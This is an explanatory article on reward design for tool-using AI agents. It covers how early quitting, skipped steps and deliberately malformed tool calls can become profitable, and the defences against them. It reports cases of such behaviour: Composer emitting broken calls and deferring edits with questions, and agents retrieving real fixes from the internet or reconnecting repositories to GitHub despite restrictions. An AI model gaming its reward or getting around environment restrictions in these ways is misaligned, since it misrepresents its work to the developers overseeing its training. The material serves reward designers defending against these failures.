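# Blocking Shortcuts in Reward Design for Tool-Using AI Agents: Early Stopping, Skipped Steps and Malformed Actions

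## What a shortcut is and when it pays

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks repeatedly, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Sometimes an agent can raise its score, or avoid losing some of it, without doing the task, and training then reinforces the behaviour that achieved this. Agents with tools have three easy ways to do it: stopping early, skipping a step that should come first, and writing commands that the software cannot run.

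Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, or specification gaming. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retells the classic case of a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, using specification gaming for the wider phenomenon of meeting the letter of an objective without its purpose, and reward hacking for cases where the exploit targets the reward or the machinery that measures it. By this definition, an agent that quits because the reward penalises work too heavily is gaming a specification, since the reward is measured correctly but the penalty is badly set.

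### A repair job from start to finish

Suppose an agent is told to fix a bug in a program, run the tests and submit the result. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with three basic tools for this kind of job: one runs shell commands, one edits files, and `submit` hands in the result. A *tool call* is a single use of one of these tools. The agent writes the tool's name and arguments in a set syntax, and the environment (the software around the model) parses the text, runs the command and returns the output.

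An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end of the run. Here the run ends when the agent calls `submit` or reaches a limit on steps. The `submit` call is the agent's *completion signal*, the action or message by which an agent declares the task finished, whether or not it is. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks the result of an episode and produces its reward. Song and colleagues use a test suite as the verifier. The repaired program must pass the tests that the buggy program failed and still pass the ones it already passed. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Reward that arrives once, at the end of an episode, is *terminal reward*.

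An agent's completion signal can disagree with the actual outcome in either direction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Song and colleagues saw the opposite early in training. About a fifth of episodes ran out of budget, some because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting. In about 24.3% of the episodes that ran out, the agent had already fixed the bug.

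### How training turns scores into behaviour

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to every possible episode. In a typical round of training, the current model attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and the verifier scores them. The training algorithm calculates how far each reward is above or below a baseline, then adjusts the model to make the tokens in above-baseline episodes more probable and those in below-baseline episodes less probable. The simplest methods apply this difference equally to every token the model wrote in an episode, so a pointless command in a successful episode becomes more likely along with the repair.

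The *group-relative advantage* is an episode's reward minus a baseline computed from other attempts at the same task, and it sets how strongly training reinforces the episode. The usual baseline is the average of the group. For a group of four:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4) / 4

Suppose one repair succeeds and three fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Advantages measured against the group average always sum to zero. Variants change the scale of the advantages but not their signs. Song and colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the other three, which gives +1 and −0.33. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

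Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The same happens when all four succeed, because every reward equals the average of 1. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the usual charts do not reveal the problem, since loss and accuracy look stable while the updates do nothing. Zero advantages are normal on hard tasks. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, screened a pool of feature-writing tasks with eight attempts each, 82.66% of the tasks they kept had no successes. A group with no successes contributes nothing to training unless another part of the reward gives its failures unequal scores.

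### Three shortcuts and their innocent look-alikes

*Early termination* means ending an episode before the work is done because stopping scores better than continuing. But an agent can also have good reason to abstain, such as when the bug report names a function that does not exist and the agent asks which one the user meant. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification at the end of the run as abstention, so silently halting part-way does not count. This rule is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could learn to phrase its quitting as a polite refusal. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs each task that an agent should decline with a near-identical one that it should carry out, and an agent that refuses everything scores zero on the pairs.

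A *skipped prerequisite* is a required earlier step, such as a test run or an identity check, that the agent leaves out. The agent in the running example is instructed to run the tests before it submits, so submitting without a test run skips a prerequisite even if the repair is perfect. It is not required to read the project's documentation, so finding the bug without doing so only saves time. In a guide, Anthropic warns against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. The same guide's sketch of a customer-refund task still lists an identity check among the required calls. This is consistent with the warning, because a refund that reaches the right customer leaves the same final balance whether or not the agent checked who was asking, so a verifier that checks only the balance cannot detect the omission.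 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that supervision of the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

A *malformed action* is an output that the environment cannot parse or execute as a valid tool call, such as one with a missing bracket or a misnamed argument. Models produce many of these early in training, while the syntax is new to them, and the errors should become rarer as training continues. *Malformed-action flooding* is when a model produces many malformed actions because they lose less reward than real attempts. A single transcript often cannot show whether the errors come from inexperience or flooding. Better evidence is how their frequency changes over training and how it responds to a change in the penalty.

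Zhang and colleagues saw a case that is hard to classify as either clumsiness or flooding. Their grading of office tasks, which relied partly on a language model as judge, was too lenient about broken calls. At training step 93, one episode earned the full reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected the agent's output 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office-task episodes used for training contained parser rejections, as did 94.3% of the agent's turns. A transcript from the same stage of training shows the agent trying and failing to correct its syntax, which looks more like incompetence than an attempt to save effort. But the errors were becoming more common, and the lenient grading had removed most of the incentive to avoid them.

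### The profitability condition

Training favours a shortcut when its expected reward (the average over many attempts) is higher than that of honest work, after subtracting penalties from both.

If an honest attempt at the repair succeeds 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and takes ten steps with a penalty of 0.03 each, its expected value is 0.2 × 1 − 10 × 0.03 = −0.1. Quitting at once brings no reward or penalty, so its value is 0. Quitting is therefore the better choice, even though the verifier is accurate and never rewards a bad repair. Any one of three changes reverses this ranking.

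| Change to the example | Honest work | Quitting at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 0 |
| Step cost falls from 0.03 to 0.01 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Quitting costs 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Success rate rises from 20% to 50% | +0.2 | 0 |

The break-even points are a step cost of 0.02, a quitting charge of 0.1 and a success rate of 30%.

The penalty for quitting is the tricky one, because an agent that would lose 0.2 by quitting can instead call `submit` on the untouched program. That takes one step and is worth −0.03, which is again better than the −0.1 for honest work. The designer might then penalize every episode that ends without a working program, but honest attempts fail 80% of the time and would be penalized too. With a penalty of 0.2, honest work drops to −0.1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.26, which is worse than the −0.2 for quitting. Honest work comes out ahead only if the penalty exceeds 0.5.

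Rewarding justified abstention causes similar trouble. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats abstention as a way to end the run with its own fixed reward. If that reward is 0.05 and the verifier cannot distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, the agent can get 0.05 by quitting any task, including those it could have solved.

Training compares the episodes in a group rather than computing these averages directly, and the ranking emerges from many comparisons. In a group with one quitter and three honest attempts, all three honest attempts fail about 51% of the time, giving rewards of 0, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The average is −0.225, so the quitter gets an advantage of +0.225 and each honest attempt gets −0.075. The step cost makes this group reinforce quitting, even though no attempt solved the task; without it, all four episodes would score 0 and provide no training signal. When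 exactly one honest attempt succeeds, which happens about 38% of the time, that attempt scores 0.7 and gets an advantage of +0.675, which strongly reinforces whatever worked. Over all possible outcomes, though, the average advantage is +0.075 for quitting and −0.025 for an honest attempt.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves a version of the condition and tests it on models that solve mathematics problems without tools and under a hard length limit. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and no answer earns 0. If a fraction q of the answers to a problem are right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 20% when λ is 0.25. Below the threshold, not answering has a positive expected advantage.

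In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, a wrong-answer penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 18.9% of problems to 10.2%. It also reduced correct answers from 41.4% to 29.4% and raised the share of runs that hit the length limit from 36.1% to 58.2%. The set-up did not penalize length, so the models avoided answering by running to the limit. With a penalty per step, stopping immediately would have lost less reward. Without the wrong-answer penalty, the model was right in about 69% of the answers it gave, well above the 50% threshold. But training compares attempts at a single problem, and accuracy on a hard problem can be below the threshold, so avoiding an answer can still earn more reward there. The evidence is somewhat thin, with one training run for the penalty and two for the comparison, and Chen and Li say only that the pattern is consistent with the incentive.

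A model that starts below the threshold can still rise above it, because its successes also make it better at the task. Chen and Li describe how the rate at which the model attempts problems interacts with the rate at which its attempts succeed. The model gains skill only by attempting problems, but it attempts fewer of them while its skill is low. In their worked case, the penalty is 1, skill adjusts at half the pace of the decision to attempt, and 20% of attempts succeed at the start. A model that begins by attempting half the problems recovers and ends up solving all of them. One that begins by attempting a quarter eventually stops attempting any, with its success rate stuck at about 31%. The starting attempt rate that separates the two outcomes is 36%. This two-variable account is idealised, but it implies that two models with the same initial skill and the same reward can end up at opposite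 extremes.

Penalising each step can still be useful because it can speed up learning enormously. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about agents that search for a goal. If the only reward is at the goal, the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of situations that the agent may face, but with a penalty for each step it grows only polynomially. In that setting, however, the agent must reach the goal to end the penalties, whereas a `submit` tool that works at any moment lets it end them without succeeding. Discounting, which shrinks a reward the later it arrives, is a gentler way to favour short episodes. At a discount of 0.95 per step, the honest repair is worth 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.13, which is still more than 0. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language model training is done without discounting.

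The same arithmetic applies to the other two shortcuts. If one of the ten steps is the test run, skipping it saves 0.03, so under terminal reward alone the test run is worth doing only if it raises the success rate by more than three percentage points. An identity check typically doesn't raise the success rate, so any step penalty makes it worth skipping. Flooding can be worthwhile in the earlier version with a 0.2 penalty for quitting. If the penalty for each malformed action is 0.005 and running out of steps doesn't count as quitting, an agent that fills its ten steps with broken calls ends at −0.05, compared with −0.1 for honest work. Honest work scores higher only if the penalty for each broken call is more than 0.01.

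### Gates, penalties and process credit

Defences against these shortcuts fall into three types. A *gate* is a condition that must hold before the agent can earn any positive reward or take a particular action. A *path penalty* is negative reward for a specific forbidden action, whatever the final outcome. *Process credit* is positive reward for an intermediate step, such as running the tests.

Each family acts on a different part of the profitability condition, and each can fail in its own way. A gate removes the shortcut's reward, but this doesn't help in the opening example, where quitting beats an honest attempt even though it earns no reward. Path penalties lower the shortcut's return, but if honest attempts also trigger them, the agent can fall into an *inaction trap*, where it avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. Process credit raises the value of honest work, but an agent can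 also collect it without completing the task. With a credit of 0.05 for each test run and a step cost of 0.03, an agent that runs the tests ten times and repairs nothing ends at +0.2. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) pairs its process credit with a check on individual tool calls that is worth either −1 or 0, so the agent can never gain reward from the check.

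## Broken tool calls that escaped punishment: Cursor's Composer

Composer is the coding model in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, but also on live use, because users are harder to simulate than computers. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the live training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it, and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs the new version through test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

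Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward that a real attempt would probably have brought. Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

### How an unrewarded behaviour can grow

Cursor never rewarded a broken call, and a discarded example doesn't change the model. Broken calls can still become more common. The probabilities of a model's options must add up to 1, so making one option less likely makes the others more likely.

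*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a small example. A model scores four actions and converts the scores into probabilities, which all start at 25%. It tries one action and receives a reward of 1. Before scaling by the step size, the update raises that action's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three by 0.25. If the reward is −0.6 instead, the same formula lowers the chosen action's score by 0.45 and raises each of the others by 0.15, although the model tried none of them.

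In an illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from Cursor, a model facing a hard task can make either an honest attempt or a broken call. Success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, so they average −0.6. The model starts out making an honest attempt 90% of the time, and the developer drops every broken call. With a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, an update on an honest attempt with the average reward lowers the honest score by 0.06 and raises the broken-call score by 0.06. The probability of a broken call rises from 10% to 11.1%. After ten such updates, it is about 60%.

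The general formula makes the incentive clearer. If p is the probability of an honest attempt, R_h its average reward and R_b the average reward of a broken call, the expected change in the honest score per attempt, before multiplying by the step size, is

p(1 − p)(R_h − R_b)

Without a baseline, dropping the broken calls removes the R_b term, which has the same effect as setting R_b to 0. A reward of 0 is a good result on a task where honest attempts average −0.6, but on an easier task where they average +0.4, the same rule makes honest attempts more common. This would explain why the broken calls appeared on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" the trick and broke its calls deliberately, but the same effect would occur even if the model had no information about the filter.

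A baseline can remove the drift, but only if it comes from kept attempts at the same task. Suppose the developer keeps five honest attempts, one successful and four not. Against their average reward of −0.6, the success has an advantage of +1.6 and each failure −0.4. These cancel, so the broken calls gain nothing on average, but they don't become rarer either, because they aren't penalized. If the baseline is instead an average over all tasks, say +0.2, honest attempts at the hard task have a mean advantage of −0.8 and the drift is faster than with no baseline.

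Cursor does not publish what baseline, if any, it uses in live training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several attempts at each prompt in simulated training, but a user's request normally gets only one, so there is no group of attempts to average. Broken calls became more common, which suggests that any live baseline did not cancel the drift.

Under the formula, counting a broken call as a negative example makes honest work the better option only if R_b is below R_h. A reward of −0.3 for a broken call is still higher than the −0.6 average for honest work on the hard task. Scoring a broken call as a complete failure, at −1, is safer because honest work cannot average less than that.

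### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid negative reward by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function, which they don't specify, created an incentive that "never reverses", and that editing would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

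This is harder to fix than the broken calls because asking is sometimes right. A developer can penalise every broken call, since no user wants one. But a question about an ambiguous request can prevent a bad edit, and penalising every question would bring back the over-eager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid.

An earlier Cursor product shows how the reward for not acting determines when a model acts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward for Cursor Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. If showing nothing earned 0.1, the threshold would rise to 35%. The resulting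 model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of opportunities, so a fall in activity is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

Applying the same reward to edits shows how an incentive might reverse. Suppose an ambiguous request gives an edit a 20% chance of acceptance, and asking a question first raises this to 60%. Editing immediately is worth −0.05. If the reward gives the question 0 and ignores the eventual edit, asking scores higher. But asking then also scores higher on any clear request where the edit is risky, and it still does after the user has answered. If the reward instead credits the question with the eventual edit and subtracts 0.05 for the interruption, asking is worth 0.30 on the ambiguous request. On a clear request with a 60% chance of acceptance either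 way, editing immediately is worth 0.35 and asking is worth 0.30, so the model should edit without asking.

This requires a reward covering the whole exchange, but most of Composer's feedback concerned a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge complete outcomes. Cursor also tests Composer 2 on ambiguous prompts and, separately, on questions where it should leave the code alone. The second test alone could not detect the problem described here, since a model that never edits would do well on it.

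The evidence for both incidents is Cursor's own account. Cursor does not publish the rewards involved or how often Composer emitted broken calls before or after the fix. Its post includes a chart of the edit percentage over time, but the text does not state how far editing fell. The post reports tests on users of Composer 1.5, in which edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Those figures measure live training as a whole, so they cannot show how much either fix contributed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. That kind of analysis could separate the drift from other causes.

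### What to do with a malformed action

Developers can treat a malformed action in several other ways. The table applies the main ones to the hard task above, where honest work averages −0.6. An honest slip is a real attempt with one syntax error, and flooding is an episode of only broken calls.

| Treatment | Cost of an honest slip | Value of flooding | Does flooding beat honest work? |
|---|---|---|---|
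| Drop the episode, no baseline | Nothing learned from the episode | 0 | Yes |
| Mask the episode, baseline from the other attempts | Nothing learned from the episode | No push either way | No, but it doesn't fade |
| Subtract 0.1 once, with no charge for failing | 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Subtract 0.1 once, on top of the charge for failing | 0.1 | −1.1 | No |
| Use up a turn, running out scores 0 | One turn | 0 | Yes |
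| Use up a turn, running out counts as failure | One turn | −1 | No |
| Make broken calls impossible | None | Unavailable | No |

#### Masking

Masking keeps an episode in the batch but excludes some or all of its tokens from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. All agent training uses some masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to train on the tokens the model chose, including its tool calls, and mask the text that the tools returned. Under this rule a broken call stays in the loss, but masking the whole episode removes it, along with any other mistakes the model made.

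The exemption can have a good reason. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, train models to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a Python interpreter. They define a *void turn* as a response with neither a complete code block nor a final answer, such as half a program or repetitive text. In their account, unfamiliar tool output leads the model to write increasingly improbable tokens, which cause very large updates and destabilise training. Penalising the whole episode would also penalise sensible early turns for a later failure, which pushes the model towards answering in one turn. Their method masks every episode that contains a void turn.

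Starting from a 7-billion-parameter base model, this method scored 50.5% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Ordinary multi-turn training scored 20.8%. Stopping the model at a void turn but keeping the episode in the loss scored 26.1%, so most of the gain came from masking those episodes out of the loss. On the easier MATH500 set, the scores were 88.4%, 73.1% and 77.3%, in the same order. All scores are the best within 1,000 training steps, chosen because the weaker methods were unstable.

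Xue and colleagues mask failures much as Cursor dropped them, yet their model improved, probably because they use group-relative advantages, which remove or even reverse the drift. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses a version that excludes void episodes from the loss but still counts them in the group average. Suppose a group has the five honest attempts from the earlier example and three void ones. If the void episodes score −1, the group average is −0.75 and the honest attempts have a mean advantage of +0.15, so honest work becomes more likely. If the void episodes score 0, the average is −0.375 and the honest attempts have a mean advantage of −0.225, so training favours flooding again.

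The benefit of masking also varies with the setting. In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested void-turn filtering with a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Filtering reached a success rate of 76.20%, compared with 81.64% for their own method, which cuts off unproductive reasoning and regenerates turns that make no progress. Their base algorithm without filtering reached 73.83%, with a spread of about 3 points, so filtering may have added very little. Their models had already learned the syntax by training on their own successful episodes, so they probably had fewer void turns to remove.

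An exemption can also cover more than the developer intended. *VeriGraph* (2026) masks an episode if the agent doesn't submit an answer before its turns run out, or if none of its tool calls succeeds. This is meant to keep the model from imitating its own malformed output early in training. But the rule also exempts an agent that never submits, and it treats an agent that makes one good call and dozens of broken ones as valid. Whether either behavior increases the agent's reward depends on the rest of the reward design. Cursor decided against a similar exemption for Composer 2 attempts that exceed the maximum length. It saw no benefit from masking them in small trials, and cites earlier work in which masking made outputs grow too quickly.

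#### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty keeps malformed actions in training but lowers their reward. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the final reward when an output fails a strict format check, which requires exactly one reasoning section and one action section. If a more lenient parser can still find the action, the environment runs it anyway, so a model that misplaces a tag loses 0.1 of its reward but still gets its turn. They apply the same penalty to all the methods they compare, so the results don't show how much it helps.

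On WebShop, where a failed purchase earns between 0 and 1 depending on how well the product matches, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to make flooding score worse than an honest attempt that fails. In the Composer example, the same penalty would not be enough if it replaced the penalty for failure, because −0.1 is better than −0.6. It therefore matters whether the penalty is added to the outcome reward or replaces it. Poolside's Laguna models, the subject of the next section, also had a penalty for tool errors.

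A larger penalty guards better against flooding but discourages unfamiliar actions. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) scores a malformed answer −2 and any other answer from 0 to 1, depending on how well it matches the correct one. Suppose a familiar approach always produces valid output and scores 0.5, while a new one produces malformed output 10% of the time. With the −2 penalty, the new approach must score about 0.78 when its output is valid to match the familiar one's average. With a penalty of 0.1, it needs only about 0.57. Under the larger penalty, the model may never practise the new approach enough to make its output reliable.

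Penalties also fall on accidental failures. In one of Wang and colleagues' WebShop episodes, the user wanted a men's shirt in a women's fit, and the model used up its output allowance reasoning about the contradiction without writing an action for the environment to run. Clicking through to the next page would have been sensible. A penalty treats this output the same as a deliberately broken call.

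#### Charging the turn

A developer can also let a malformed action use up one of the agent's limited turns, as a verified-code environment discussed later does. An agent that makes honest mistakes can often still finish. If a repair needs seven valid calls and the limit is ten, an agent that gets 10% of its calls wrong has enough turns 99% of the time, and one that gets 30% wrong has enough 65% of the time. But losing a turn only deters an agent that wants to use it. If running out of turns scores better than a failed repair, the agent still has a reason to flood the environment with malformed calls, so the environment should score both outcomes the same.

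In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, malformed calls had too little consequence because the training software returned each parsing error to the model and let it continue. After about 40 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model frequently collapsed into making large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. This looks like flooding, though it might also be the kind of instability that Xue and colleagues describe. The remedy was to end the episode at the first invalid call and count it as a format violation.

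Ending the episode at the first broken call prevents flooding, but it is far harsher on agents early in training. An agent with a 10% error rate would finish the repair that needs seven valid calls only 48% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate only 8% of the time. The agent also loses the chance to practice a useful skill, reading an error message and correcting itself.

#### Making malformed actions impossible

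*Action masking* removes invalid options before the model chooses, usually by setting their probability to almost zero. Masking the loss, by contrast, happens after the model has acted. Huang and Ontañón compared action masking with penalties in a small strategy game, where an agent earns 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it to base. A randomly chosen unit is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only about 0.3% on a 24 × 24 map. The table gives the average return over four runs at the end of training.

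| Treatment of invalid actions | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Action masking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agents made almost no invalid choices of unit but harvested nothing, an inaction trap. With no penalty on the 10 × 10 map, they made about 193 invalid choices in games of at most 200 steps. Every setting failed on the larger maps, including no penalty, so the size of the penalty explains only part of the result. Valid actions were so rare there that the agents hardly ever discovered what earned reward. Agents with the mask found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time, while the others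 needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

When the mask was removed after training, the agents trained on the 24 × 24 map earned less than half their former return and made about 150 invalid choices per game, because they had never needed to learn which units were valid. A developer who trains with a mask should therefore keep it in deployment.

*Constrained decoding* is the counterpart for language models. As the model writes a tool call, the software blocks every token that would break the required syntax. Formatting errors therefore can't spoil an honest attempt, and the model can't produce a flood of unparseable calls. Wang and colleagues use a limited form. When the model's reasoning stops making progress or reaches its limit, their software forces the tokens that end the reasoning and open the action, which prevents failures like the one with the shirt. Without this intervention, the success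 rate fell from 81.64% to 73.27%, though some of the difference may come from the shorter reasoning.

A constraint on syntax doesn't guarantee that a call can run. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own outputs. In one experiment, the researchers removed all feedback that would make a token less likely. The model still learned the task it trained on, but on a separate customer-service benchmark, 7,531 of its 8,573 parseable calls named tools that did not exist. A stricter constraint could limit the model to the names of available tools. Even then, an agent could fill its turns with valid but pointless calls, such as rereading the same file, so the reward for an unfinished episode still matters.

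#### Correcting the single turn

Cursor later added a way to correct broken tool calls that doesn't depend on the final reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one call to a missing tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely affects the episode's reward. A penalty large enough to be noticeable would also punish hundreds of good decisions. Cursor instead inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to make a similar choice without the hint.

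This correction does little to discourage honest exploration, since the rest of the episode keeps its reward. It directly discourages the broken call, even when the episode as a whole scores well. But if the reward still favours flooding, the correction works against the reward, and Cursor has not published figures showing which is stronger.

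## A chain of checks with one source of positive reward: Poolside's Laguna models

Composer got a better reward for broken calls than for honest failures because honest failures brought negative reward. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, scores an honest failure at 0 and the shortcuts slightly below 0. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reward rules for two models trained to repair code repositories, work in a command-line shell and solve mathematics problems with a code tool.

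When an episode ends, a program applies four checks in a fixed order, and the first one that fails sets the reward.

| Order | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malformed tool call or broken chat format | −0.1 |
| 2 | Agent exits before a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| 3 | Episode reaches the time limit or step limit | 0 |
| 4 | Verifier | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail |

### From parsing to the verifier

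Poolside applies the parsing penalty only to the last turn, so that it corrects the model's formatting without overwhelming the verifier's reward. It is unclear from Poolside's wording whether a malformed call earlier in the episode would also trigger the check. If it did, an agent that made one malformed call and then fixed the bug would score −0.1 instead of 1. But the check probably covers only the final turn, because Poolside describes a separate penalty for chains of malformed calls in episodes that still reach the verifier.

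The second check targets early termination by requiring a minimum number of tool calls. Poolside doesn't publish the minimum, which it tuned to suppress episodes that "give up" before verifying the solution. Because this check comes before the verifier, a correct repair with too few calls also scores −0.1. Suppose the minimum is five, and an agent fixes a typo in three calls by reading the file, editing it and running the tests. Reading any two files before submitting would raise its reward from −0.1 to 1. The rule can therefore teach the agent to make unnecessary calls on easy tasks.

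Poolside limits this problem by choosing which tasks to train on. It drops tasks that the starting model always or never solved in earlier attempts, and samples the rest in proportion to their failure rate. A task with a 90% success rate therefore appears one-ninth as often as a task with a 10% success rate.

An episode that reaches a limit scores 0 with no further penalty. If the agent submits before then, the verifier runs the repository's own tests on a repair, checks the final state of the machine after a shell task, or compares a mathematical answer with the correct number. For the repair tasks it builds from public code changes, Poolside also requires an empty solution to fail the tests, so submitting the untouched program can't earn the reward of 1.

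### Why nothing else pays

Poolside gives positive reward only for passing the verifier, even on long tasks, and its other rewards are all small penalties. An agent that fails the verifier therefore can't score above 0, so it can't earn credit for intermediate steps such as reading files or running tests repeatedly.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) takes the opposite approach and rewards tool calls to encourage tool use. Success earns 1 and failure −1, and each turn with a valid tool call adds 0.1, up to a total of 1. The cap is meant to stop the agent from repeating meaningless calls for reward. But if the terms count equally, ten turns with pointless calls offset the whole penalty for failure. A successful agent always outscores a failed one, but among failed agents, those that made more calls score higher. Under Laguna's rules, calls beyond the minimum add no reward unless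 they help the agent pass the verifier.

Relying on one source of reward makes passing the verifier dishonestly much more valuable than any other shortcut. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), the announcement of a later model, describes this in evaluations with internet access. Early in post-training, a judge model flagged fewer than 2% of runs as possible reward hacking. Later it flagged more than half of the runs on one family of repair benchmarks, where the agent had found the original repository or code change online and applied the published fix. Poolside considers this good behaviour for a coding agent in ordinary use, but it spoils the measurement. Instructing the agent not to use direct solutions found online generally brought the rate back below 2%.

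Agents can also look up the answer during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that reconnected a local repository to GitHub and retrieved the real fix, even though the developers had removed the link and the later code changes. The developers then blocked any tool call that combined a repository address with a network command. None of Laguna's three checks before the verifier would catch this, because the agent makes valid calls, makes enough of them and finishes in time.

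### A penalty for the failed step alone

Separately from the four checks, Poolside applies a −0.05 penalty to the tokens of any step whose tool call led to an error, but not to the rest of the episode.

How much the penalty discourages an error depends on how the attempts in the group turn out. Poolside doesn't state exactly how it combines the penalty with the advantage. If it adds the two, a failed step in an episode with an advantage of +1 still gets +0.95, so training makes that step more likely. In an episode with an advantage of −0.64, the failed step gets −0.69, which is only slightly worse than the other steps. The penalty determines whether training makes a step more or less likely only when the episode's advantage is close to zero, as it is when every attempt in the group succeeds or every attempt fails.

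Poolside doesn't specify whether a failing test counts as a tool error. Test commands usually return an error code when a test fails, and good programmers often run a failing test first to reproduce a bug. If Poolside's software counts that code as a tool error, it penalizes a step that a careful agent should take.

Other developers also penalise individual steps, with some differences in scope and size:

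- *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a penalty on the tokens of calls with invalid syntax, which is narrower than Laguna's rule because a well-formed call can still fail. It doesn't give the size of the penalty.
- *CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code, assigns −0.5 to each turn whose code fails. It also passes a discounted share back to earlier turns. With a discount of 0.5, a failure on the third turn costs the second turn 0.25 and the first 0.125.
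- *Agent World Model* (2026) ends the episode at the first wrongly formatted call, with a reward of −1. This also saves computation.

The *CodeDance* penalty is nominally ten times as large as Laguna's, but the difference has no effect because *CodeDance* subtracts the batch average from these turn scores and divides by their standard deviation. Replacing −0.5 with −0.05 would give the same result. The more important difference is which turns each rule penalises. If a bad edit on the first turn makes a command fail on the third, Laguna's rule penalises only the third turn, while the *CodeDance* rule penalises all three. The *CodeDance* rule can therefore penalise the step that caused the failure, but it also penalises harmless earlier steps.

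### Trying the three shortcuts

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Ignoring the small penalties for tool errors, its average reward is 0.1. Exiting immediately earns −0.1, so the agent should try. This holds even at very low success rates, because Laguna has no penalty for failing and none of the per-step penalties that made quitting better in the opening repair job.

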